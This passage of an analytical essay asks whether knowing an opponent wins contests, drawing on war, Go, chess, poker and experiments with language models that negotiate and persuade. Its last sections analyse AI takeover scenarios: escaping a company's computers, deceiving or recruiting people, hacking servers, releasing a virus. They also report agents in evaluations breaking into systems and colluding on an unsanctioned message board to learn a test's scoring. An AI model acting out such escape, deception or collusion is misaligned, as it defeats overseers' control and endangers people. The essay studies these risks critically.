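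This study comes closest to measuring strategic success, but it doesn't measure knowledge. Heavy vehicles could contribute to defeat in other ways, for example by damaging farmland or by leading generals to favor big operations too much. The old armies were also often brutal, and they may have won partly because they could starve or terrorize a population, which takes much less understanding than telling rebels from bystanders. Lyall and Wilson acknowledge that their statistics can't test information starvation directly.

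They therefore compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had one armoured vehicle for every ten soldiers and mostly patrolled in them. The 101st Airborne, under Petraeus, had one vehicle for every 68 soldiers, and few of the vehicles were armoured. It sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. Its officers got to know shopkeepers, imams and sheikhs, and the researchers judge that it did better. But they interviewed only 25 soldiers and marines, and one of the researchers had served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans. The 4th also had to control Saddam Hussein's home region. Van Wie, who studied American and British units in Iraq with Jacob Walden, argues that the number of vehicles matters less by itself than in combination with how commanders use their forces.

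Officers of the 101st Airborne Division noticed that Iraqis told them less as the end of their tour approached, because people didn't yet trust the unit that would replace them. A much smaller force took over early in 2004. That November, insurgents overran most of the police stations in Mosul, the largest city in the area. The handover had removed both the soldiers who knew the city and most of the troops, so we can't tell which loss mattered more.

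## Experiments on opponent knowledge in games and persuasion

The American handover in Mosul removed knowledge and force together, but in a game a researcher can change one without the other. She can give a weak player detailed knowledge of a strong opponent, remove a strong player's rook, or show a negotiator the other side's priorities, and keep everything else the same. She also decides who knows what before play begins, so she doesn't have to infer a side's understanding from its victory.

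### Poker programs that didn't study their opponents

In January 2017, the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals and won about $1.8 million in chips. Its designers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, had not shown it how people play. It developed its strategy by playing against itself an enormous number of times and shifting towards the actions that would have done better. This method approaches an equilibrium strategy, so Libratus could play safely and profit from the professionals' mistakes without needing to predict them.

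The professionals' play did influence the program in one way, because each night it calculated better responses to the bet sizes they had used most often. This repaired weaknesses in its own play but didn't exploit theirs. Two years later, Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus, which also didn't adapt to individual opponents, beat professionals at six-player tables, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a minimum result.

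Exploiting the professionals would have been riskier, for the same reason as in the two-site game. Suppose a player learns that her opponent is bluffing half the time when he bets $100 into a $100 pot. She can call every bet and gain an average of $50 per call, but if he notices and stops bluffing, she loses $100 on each call.

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had language models play long sessions of poker. Models that could remember earlier hands gradually built profiles of their opponents and used them to deceive, while models without memory never did. The models that built profiles also departed from optimal play, as a player must to exploit an opponent.

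### A weak Go player that beats a superhuman one

KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, also learned by playing against itself. In theory, an idealized version of this training reaches an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, but Go has too many positions for a real program to reach it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to find weaknesses that KataGo's training had missed.

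The adversary played repeatedly against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn. A normal Go program looks ahead by assuming that its opponent will play as it would itself. The adversary instead used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. Both players in Go see the whole board, so the adversary's advantage was in knowing how its opponent would respond, not where its opponent was. Knowing an opponent's responses is the closest equivalent in Go to knowing how an enemy's leaders think.

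The earliest adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game at a bad moment. It was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely, so Wang and colleagues trained another adversary against the repaired program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

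More computation helped KataGo only a little:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| None (no look-ahead) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it examines 4,096 positions per move, and examining ten million can take more than an hour per move. The adversary examined only 600, and letting it examine more didn't help. Its training used about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's, and it loses to human amateurs. So a player with little general skill beat a superhuman one because of what it had learned about that particular opponent.

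Most of what the adversary had learned was useful only against KataGo. The adversary won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of its games against two other superhuman programs. But a Go expert on the research team studied its games, learned its method and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat one of the two other programs. The same knowledge worked against more opponents when he used it, which suggests that general skill and knowledge of an opponent are complements here.

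KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a later version, but after some further training it won 47 per cent of games against a version examining 4,096 positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- **More training on known attacks.** New adversaries beat the strongest KataGo network of December 2023 in 91 per cent of games when it examined 512 positions per move, and a May 2024 network in 56 per cent even when it examined 65,536.
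- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender. The last attacker still won 42 per cent of games against the final defender at 65,536 positions. A new attacker won 81 per cent at 512, after using less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defender.
- **A different kind of neural network.** A Go program built on a vision transformer also lost to ring attacks.

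The defenders usually beat the attackers they had trained against, but lost to new ones. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily tell these attacks are variations on one idea, while KataGo apparently learned each variation separately.

These results are strong evidence that knowledge of one opponent can overcome a huge gap in skill. But they required conditions that a general rarely has. The adversary could, in effect, check how its opponent would respond to any position, and it could practice many thousands of times against an opponent that never learned from the games.

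To exploit a weakness, an opponent must also be able to create the situation that exposes it. Stockfish is a chess engine rated more than 800 points above the best human ever. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions that the engine evaluates as winning, although a beginner can see they are drawn. People who know about this flaw still lose to Stockfish, presumably because they can't steer an ordinary game into such a position.

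### Chess without a rook

Chess players have long evened out games by having the stronger player start without a piece. Giving engines the same handicap roughly measures how much material superior skill is worth.

Ordinary chess engines aren't designed to play people from a material handicap, because they choose moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply. An engine that starts a knight down will therefore evaluate every move as losing, and won't particularly favour the moves that people find hardest to answer. The engine Komodo Dragon played three matches against grandmasters without one of its knights, winning 3 games, drawing 8 and losing 10, a score of 33 per cent.

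*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how contributors to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, gave it better knowledge of its opponents. They fine-tuned it on games in which it started without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human players. The new version won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, a score of 83 per cent. Part of this improvement over the engine Komodo may come from differences in hardware, opponents or search rather than from training on human-like play. A participant in the forum discussion *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* thinks the specialized version plays the trickiest move instead of the strongest one, and would probably do less well against other engines.

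The chess engine Leela can compete with masters even when it starts without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games at this handicap against players ranging from good club level to international master. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine played at blitz speed. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Every human who won played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by another engine, and some who scored 90 to 92 per cent lost.

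Much of the engine's apparent ability to do without a rook depends on its human opponents having too little time to think. In blitz games (mostly three minutes per side plus two seconds a move), it started without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. In slower games, by Leela Chess Zero's estimate, an international master would score 50% against it. Its performance rating was about 600 points higher in blitz than in the slower games.

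Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the engine played without its queen and its opponent without one knight. The project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Several grandmasters and international masters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded, scoring 20 to 14. Xiong had learned about the engine as well. He had a losing record on his first day, and said that earlier practice against the project's other handicap bots had helped.

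These handicaps are smaller than they look. By the point values taught to beginners, each side starts with 39 points of material, and a player without a rook has 34, or 13 per cent less. A player who gives up a queen for a knight has 30 points against the opponent's 36. A rebel group may start with less than a tenth of a government's strength, and these matches give no evidence that an engine could beat a competent player after giving up nine tenths of its pieces.

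Unlike the Go adversary, the chess engine had learned how strong players in general make mistakes, and it played much the same way against all of them. This kind of knowledge is less effective against any one opponent, but it works on people the engine has never played.

### Language models that predict well and still lose

*Observer, Not Player* (2025) points out that a winning record combines pattern recognition, planning, opponent modelling and luck in a single number. The record therefore doesn't show how well a player understood its opponents, so some recent studies measure predictions as well as results.

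The board game Diplomacy shows why understanding people might matter more with several players. Seven powers compete for Europe, and none can get far without allies. In 2021, researchers at Facebook reported that a program trained only against itself was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full seven-player game, it developed a style that fitted badly with programs trained on human play. The company's later program Cicero, which learned from human games and could negotiate in writing, finished in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game in an online league. Knowing how humans play seems to have been necessary here, because a plan that depends on allies fails if they don't behave as expected. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) examines how tactics such as reassuring another player relate to success.

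In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a language model negotiate the sale of a car, with ten terms to settle, including price, colour and warranty. The researchers told neither side, one side or both sides what the other cared about most, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. They scored each deal separately for each side, from 0 for the worst outcome that side would accept to 1 for its ideal.

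When only the seller knew the buyer's preferences, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller's loss is small enough to be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. Buyers who knew the seller's preferences gained only 0.016, which is well within the margin of error.

The models' written reasoning shows that they had absorbed the information. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers identified the seller's priorities with over 70 per cent accuracy. But sellers used the information mainly to give buyers what they wanted, without asking for much in return. The same model held firm when it played the buyer, so training that makes language models agreeable doesn't seem to explain the sellers' behaviour. Requiring both sides to name a concession and a demand before each offer didn't make the deals more efficient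 either.

Cosentino and colleagues gave their negotiators the other side's priorities. *Mind or Message?* (2026) found that working them out from conversation is harder. Its negotiators identified their partner's top priority 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and misjudged the worst deal the partner would accept by about 23 points on a 100-point scale. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Models that only read the transcript did about as well as those that had taken part.

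A simulated crisis showed even more clearly that predicting an opponent well does not necessarily lead to winning. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model predicted its opponent's next action on a scale whose maximum, 1,000, meant all-out nuclear war. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

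In games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4's predictions were off by 85 points on average and GPT-5.2's by 97. Claude won all six of its games against the other models, while GPT-5.2 lost all four of its own. Gemini 3 Flash was the worst predictor, with an average error of 149, but it beat GPT-5.2 in their only game without a deadline. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, which is a dangerous kind of error, but its main problem seems to have been how it used its predictions. Its own assessments described it as aware of the situation but not correcting its behaviour.

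In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight and Claude won only two of six. In one of Claude's losses, it was far ahead with one turn left and wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat suggested its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but it predicted a milder move and lost to a nuclear attack. Israeli officers had similarly taken Hamas's restraint as evidence that it would stay restrained. In both the games and the Israeli case, past behaviour was a good guide until the opponent had a reason to change.

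Twenty-one games is a small sample, and newer models have replaced all three that were tested. The deadline games also used different scenarios from the others, so the deadline may not explain the whole reversal. The simulation counted a knockout as a win even if the winner used nuclear weapons, which few governments would call strategic success.

### Personal data and persuasion

An adversary may also use knowledge of people to change their minds. Experiments on persuasion can compare the same language model with and without information about the person it is talking to.

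In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) arranged 600 short online debates among 900 people. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4 on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, participants' odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than when they debated a human who lacked it.

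That figure also includes the difference between GPT-4 and a human, so it doesn't measure what the personal data added. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22 per cent, an effect that could easily be chance. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives about 1.49, so the data seem to have raised GPT-4's odds of success by about 49 per cent. The original article called this difference statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) acknowledged a calculation error and reported that it isn't. The plausible range for the data's effect on the odds runs from a 3 per cent decrease to a 128 per cent increase. Humans given the same data did slightly worse than humans without it, though that too may be chance.

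Other researchers still misread the headline figure of 81 per cent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, describes it as the gain over a persuader without personal data and cites it as grounds for a consensus that personalization is decisive.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger test, in which nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant. Some versions received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and others also learned from details such as age and party. The table shows how much each improvement added to the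 change in opinion.

| Improvement | Additional change, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies that a second model predicts will persuade (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The personal data did make the models more persuasive, but no method of using them added more than one point. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

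The model that chose among possible replies had learned from more than 56,000 earlier conversations which arguments tend to change people's minds. It therefore supplied knowledge of how people in general think, like the chess engine's knowledge of human mistakes. The improvement was much smaller, at 0.63 points, for commercial models, which may already have contained most of this knowledge. Adding details about the individual participant to this general knowledge helped little.

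The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each of their four main conditions, and their corrected range includes a very small effect of personal data. Differences in design may also have mattered. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for facts, so choosing the right argument for the person may have been more important. They also assigned participants a side to defend. People arguing for an assigned position reveal less about what they really think, which would make advance information about them more useful. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, participants could tell the model why they disagreed. Nobody has yet tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time.

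An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that GPT-4's written political messages were persuasive, but no more so when tailored to people's characteristics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with their critics that this didn't show personalization can't work, and said an effect might appear with better models or other methods. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still describes the evidence as mixed, since messages matched to personality or values have beaten generic ones in some experiments. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that language models outperformed humans in appeals for donations across levels of personalization, so their advantage there didn't seem to depend on personal data.

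However, language models aren't always more persuasive than people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between the models and people, though results varied a lot between studies. Most of the models in those studies were old by current standards.

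People can also learn something about the model being used to persuade them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling participants beforehand that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 per cent. Most of the effect remained, but this was one short warning, and a determined opponent would repeat it.

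### Contests that last longer

In a long conflict, a small advantage in knowledge could add up to a large one or disappear. Suppose two sides fight 101 engagements, and whoever wins the majority wins the war. If better knowledge gives one side a 55 per cent chance in each engagement, it wins the war about 84 per cent of the time. But if the opponent works out what is happening after ten engagements and restores even odds, the side's chance of winning the war falls to about 54 per cent. The value of the knowledge depends mostly on how long the opponent takes to adapt, which an experiment with a single game or conversation can't measure.

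The Go experiments come closest to war because both sides adapted over nine rounds. But they took turns adapting, and each attacker trained against a fixed defender. In a war, both sides change at once, and a losing side may find new allies or weapons, or stop fighting in the open. The rules of Go and chess don't let a player bring in allies or new kinds of pieces. They also define what counts as winning, and the game ends when a player wins, whereas an army that wins every battle may still have to govern the country.

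The persuasion experiments were also short. In a follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40 per cent of the change in opinion remained a month later, but that doesn't show how much would survive several years of argument with people on the other side. The participants were paid, and it isn't clear how many people would have a long political discussion with a machine without being paid. The most persuasive methods also made the models less accurate. When researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use plenty of information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Few people will check such claims within nine minutes, but some will over nine months, and they may warn others.

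Participants also risked nothing by changing their minds, unlike the elder at Mangritay, whom the Taliban might have killed for cooperating.

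## Whether knowledge of humans is what limits a misaligned AI

Some arguments about AI takeover require people to take a side at real risk to themselves, which the elder at Mangritay refused to do. Others require little of people except that they not notice what is going on. Most scenarios involve both.

One way to test whether knowledge of humans limits a misaligned AI is to imagine an AI that understands people only as well as a competent human negotiator does, but keeps its other abilities. We can then ask which step of its takeover plan would fail. If the plan still works, knowledge of humans isn't what limits the AI. A takeover may still require such knowledge, since even this AI would know a great deal about people, as any language model does.

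### Bostrom's superpowers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. Four have little to do with human minds: improving its own intelligence, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The other two are strategizing and social manipulation. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes strategizing as the power to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. Social manipulation would let the AI win human supporters or, if its makers confined it, persuade a guard to let it out.

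In Bostrom's main scenario, the AI becomes better at AI research than its makers and improves itself. It then prepares in secret until it can act openly, perhaps with weapons nobody else has. An AI with only ordinary insight into people could still do the research and build the weapons. Preparing in secret would be harder, because the AI would have to hide its aims from its makers and might need people to do laboratory work for it.

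However, Bostrom's AI wouldn't have to start with superior insight. The reading guide points out that an AI with strong AI research skills might be able to build its own social skills. It would then resemble Cortés, who learned most of what he knew about the Aztecs after he landed.

The exception is a confined AI that can only talk to a guard. It is limited by how well it reads the guard, and its skill at chemistry won't help until it gets out, unless the guard has a sick child and the AI can offer a cure.

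*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, summarizes the premise that the AI would have the "cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on earth, including people, under its control. The physical means matter because understanding people cannot replace a factory, though it may help an AI gain access to one.

### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

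Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs would be dangerous even if each were only about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer, because there could be so many of them. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just trained one can use the same computers to run a great many copies.

Suppose training takes 10³⁰ calculations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ per second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a copy uses about 3 × 10²¹ calculations a year. The computing power that went into training could then run

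10³⁰ ÷ (3 × 10²¹) ≈ 300 million

copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million, which is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, reserves included. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the ones they had. He compares them to a huge, growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down our civilization using only the internet.

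The obvious defence is to switch the computers off, so Karnofsky's AIs would need servers that nobody could shut down. They might hack their company's computers and give the appearance of normal work. Or they might recruit people to rent buildings and servers for them, using deception, threats, or a sincere promise to treat their helpers well after the takeover.

Recruiting requires some understanding of people, but approaching many people can partly make up for poor judgement. If only one person in 10,000 would agree to help, an AI whose copies approached a million people would still find 100 recruits. But if one person in 1,000 reported the approach to the police, the police would get 1,000 reports. Knowing whom to approach would therefore help the AI mainly by keeping the plan secret.

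Karnofsky thinks the AIs might survive partial discovery. People might notice a group of AIs gathering resources and behaving badly without realizing how large the threat was, and by then the AIs might have enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate. This is possible, but governments have attacked much better-armed opponents on much weaker evidence.

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. His conclusion depends far more on this assumption than on how well the AIs understand people.

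### Two stories from 2025

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025, follows a fictional American company that uses AIs to speed up its AI research. The company finds evidence that one of its systems is misaligned. In one of the two endings, its leaders keep using the system because they fear losing a race with China. The system designs a successor loyal to it. The successor wins the trust of officials, who let it direct the construction of robot factories. In 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

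An AI with ordinary insight into people could still do the research in this story and design the weapons. It might fail to win over the officials, but much of what persuades them is their fear of China, which no AI had to create. In the other ending, the company's leaders decide to slow down and humans stay in control, so in this scenario a few people's judgement can apparently determine the outcome. An AI that was better at influencing those people would have a better chance. The scenario is a forecast written as a story, so it is evidence of what its authors find plausible rather than of how officials would behave.

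Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rely less on any one account of how an AI would defeat humans. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare the problem to playing a chess engine, where you can predict that you will lose without being able to predict its moves. Their example is an AI that copies itself out of its company's computers, obtains money, finds people to do its physical work and eventually releases an engineered virus. The AI needs to understand people well enough to hire and deceive them, as many human criminals do.

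Yudkowsky and Soares also compare us to Aztecs who see Spanish ships arrive and cannot guess what a gun does. The Aztecs in this comparison lack knowledge of metals and gunpowder, and the Spaniards don't need to understand Aztec society for their guns to work. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore attribute much of the AI's advantage to understanding nature better than we do.

If an AI has several routes to the same end, being bad at one of them matters less. Suppose it needs secure servers and can get them by persuading somebody (30 per cent), paying somebody (50 per cent) or hacking (50 per cent), with independent chances of success. Its chance of succeeding in at least one way is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 82 per cent. If it can't persuade anyone, that falls only to 75 per cent. If its chance of persuading somebody doubles to 60 per cent, its overall chance rises to 90 per cent.

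The many-routes argument is hard to test, though, because its defenders can answer any blocked route by proposing another. Chess also gives it only limited support. The engine and its opponent normally start with equal pieces, and the odds games showed that a strong human can beat a far better player who starts with too few. A newly escaped AI would likewise start with far fewer resources than humanity has.

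### Chaos and the Swedish army's tests

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) accept that AI will outperform people in many fields, including hacking, but doubt that it would have much advantage in the long-range planning that a takeover requires.

Barak and Edelman divide work by how soon someone can judge the result. An engineer can check a bridge design or a piece of software when it is finished, but nobody can be confident about a company's ten-year strategy until the company has tried it. They expect AI to be most useful for work that can be judged soon. A misaligned AI with long-term plans would therefore face people who had their own AIs to do excellent engineering and security work. For it to dominate those people, AIs with long-term goals would have to be far more powerful than AIs without such goals in several key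 fields, and Barak and Edelman see little evidence that this will happen.

Barak and Edelman's main reason is that in a chaotic system, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose a weather forecaster's error doubles every two days. Ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000, so measurements 1,000 times as accurate would keep her forecasts useful for only about 20 days longer. After that, the seasonal average would be just as accurate. They think business and politics are similar, because many people react to one another and each person is hard to predict.

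They support this with the cognitive tests that Swedish men take when they enter the army. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues had matched the results with the men's later occupations.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
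| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayor | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Member of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyer or judge | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economist | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctor | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The executives and politicians, whose decisions have the longest horizons, generally earn more than the doctors and economists but score lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

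The scores show that most leaders aren't geniuses, but they are weaker evidence about whether genius would help. Among the chief executives, the average score is higher at larger companies, as you would expect if ability helped at least a little.

Selection for other qualities also lowers the average cognitive ability of those chosen. Suppose companies choose the best man in a thousand on a weighted mix of cognitive ability and unrelated qualities such as charm and stamina. If only cognitive ability counted, those chosen would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. Since the heads of large companies average 0.85, the correlation between cognitive ability and suitability for the job would be about 0.85 ÷ 3.4, or one quarter. Each extra standard deviation of cognitive ability would then make a man about a quarter of a standard deviation more suitable, a modest gain.

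Nobody knows whether that relationship would continue far beyond the human range, and the Swedish data can't show this because they cover only humans. If it did continue, an AI ten standard deviations above the mean would gain 2.5 standard deviations in suitability from this alone. If the benefit levelled off near the top of the human range, as Barak and Edelman's argument about chaos suggests, the AI would gain much less.

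Barak and Edelman are especially sceptical about social manipulation. They observe that greater intelligence doesn't help much in talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. Some readers answered that people do get bones away from dogs, usually by offering something better. That answer is fair, but this takes a piece of meat and the knowledge that dogs like meat, not a deep understanding of dogs.

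### Growing without a forecast

A more serious objection to the argument from chaos is that resources and technology can accumulate for a long time before they reach a limit. The weather fluctuates around a seasonal average, but economies have kept growing for centuries. A planner who can't predict what the world will look like in 20 years can still be fairly sure that more money, computing power and scientific knowledge will be useful then.

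Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and one grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 20. After 20 years the first has about 6.7 times its starting resources and the second about 38 times, so the second is nearly six times as rich. The second group only needed to make a slightly better decision each year about what to build or research, without forecasting 20 years ahead.

Barak replied that the predictable part of the future usually follows a fairly simple rule, and the rest is noise that no planner can use. Simple plans would therefore do about as well as complicated ones. This may be right about forecasting, but it doesn't answer the point about growth, because the faster-growing group can carry out a simple plan better.

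Barak and Edelman have a better reply, which is that the AI's opponents would be people with AI tools. Those people would also accumulate resources, and they already own nearly everything. If both sides' wealth grew at the same rate, an AI that started with a millionth of the world's wealth would still have a millionth 20 years later. To increase its share, it would have to sustain faster growth or take what others had.

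If an AI becomes dangerous through accumulation, its advantage would come mainly from engineering and research, which Barak and Edelman expect AI to be good at, rather than from superior knowledge of humans. But it would probably need some understanding of people to stop them from interfering while it grew.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object that many arguments about AI risk infer power from capability. Capability is how well a system performs a task, while power is the ability to change the world, which also requires access to things like money, machines and legal authority. They recommend preventing capable systems from gaining power, for example by limiting what an AI system can access and by requiring it to do well in low-stakes work before anyone trusts it with more.

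Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that much of the error in political forecasts is irreducible and that people resist persuasion when they would lose something by giving in. The persuasion experiments don't test the prediction about persuasion well, because participants lost nothing by changing their minds.

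If the predictions are right, a superior understanding of humans can give an AI only a small advantage. The AI might then fail because people didn't cooperate with it, and knowing more about them wouldn't help.

They also expect AI to spread slowly. They divide the process into invention, innovation (turning an invention into a useful tool) and diffusion (getting society to adopt it), according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan notes that an AI can pass the bar exam, but that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

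AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* answers that people often adopt AI with very little caution. Its main example is the social network X, which released an untested update to its built-in AI, Grok. For several hours Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and described violent crimes. After X briefly took it down and restored it, millions of people kept asking it factual questions. *AI is not normal technology* grants that adoption will be slow where safety is critical, but still predicts that AI will change human life more than any earlier technology has.

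Both sides can point to real cases, because people are careless with chatbots but much more careful with nuclear reactors. A misaligned AI could benefit from this carelessness without having studied anyone, since users would give it access to their accounts to save themselves work.

An AI may also get access that nobody meant to give it. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. This weakens the idea that AI gets power only as fast as institutions grant it, although access to a few computers gives an AI very little power.

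### Organizations made of copies

The human cases may be a poor guide to AI, because in many of them an organization lost or ignored what its members knew. Sergeant V understood Hamas but couldn't convince a lieutenant colonel. American units in Iraq and Afghanistan went home just as they began to know their areas.

A single AI could gather the evidence, interpret it and decide what to do, so it wouldn't have to deliver a warning to a sceptical superior. Suppose there are six steps from data to action, including delivering the warning and having it believed, and each works nine times in ten. The chance of stopping an attack is then 53 per cent (0.9⁶). If delivery and belief never fail, it rises to 66 per cent (0.9⁴). If a government's leaders believed only one true warning in five, the same change would raise the chance from 12 per cent to 66.

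An AI could also keep complete records and start each new copy with all of them, which would preserve more knowledge than a brigade passes on when another brigade takes over its district.

Some evidence suggests that copies can coordinate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored, not to overthrow anyone, but they organized themselves without being told to.

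But copies share their mistakes. If 101 analysts are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they are copies that reason identically, the vote is right only 60 per cent of the time. The Israeli army had a few people, such as Sergeant V, who disagreed with the prevailing view of Hamas, but an organization of identical copies might have none. Giving copies different instructions or evidence would produce some variety, but KataGo's weakness against ring attacks shows that a system can have a blind spot that more thinking doesn't remove.

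An AI's picture of the world may also be out of date. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, while future models would train on a trillion, or 500,000 years' worth (they wrote five million, apparently by mistake). They infer that training fixes many of a model's basic abilities and that the model learns comparatively little on the job. If so, an AI could keep believing something about a government that stopped being true after its training ended, much as Israeli analysts held to an outdated belief about Egypt in 1973. Looking up recent news might not correct the mistake, because the AI could interpret the news in light of the old belief.

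The AI's opponents would adapt as well, and they would have AI to help them. Karnofsky thinks this wouldn't save us if the AIs that people relied on sided with the attackers. Barak and Edelman think people could build helpers with only short-term goals, which would have no reason to join a conspiracy. Some critics doubt that training for short tasks reliably produces short-term goals, since a system with a hidden long-term aim could behave well in training to further that aim. The central disagreement between the two sides seems to be about how training shapes an AI's aims, and has little to do with how well the AI understands us.

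### Why computer networks are different

An AI can probably act on its knowledge most easily over computer networks. An attacker who understands a flaw in a program can often write a message that exploits it, send the message anywhere in the world at almost no cost, and see at once whether it worked. If it didn't, the attacker can usually try again.

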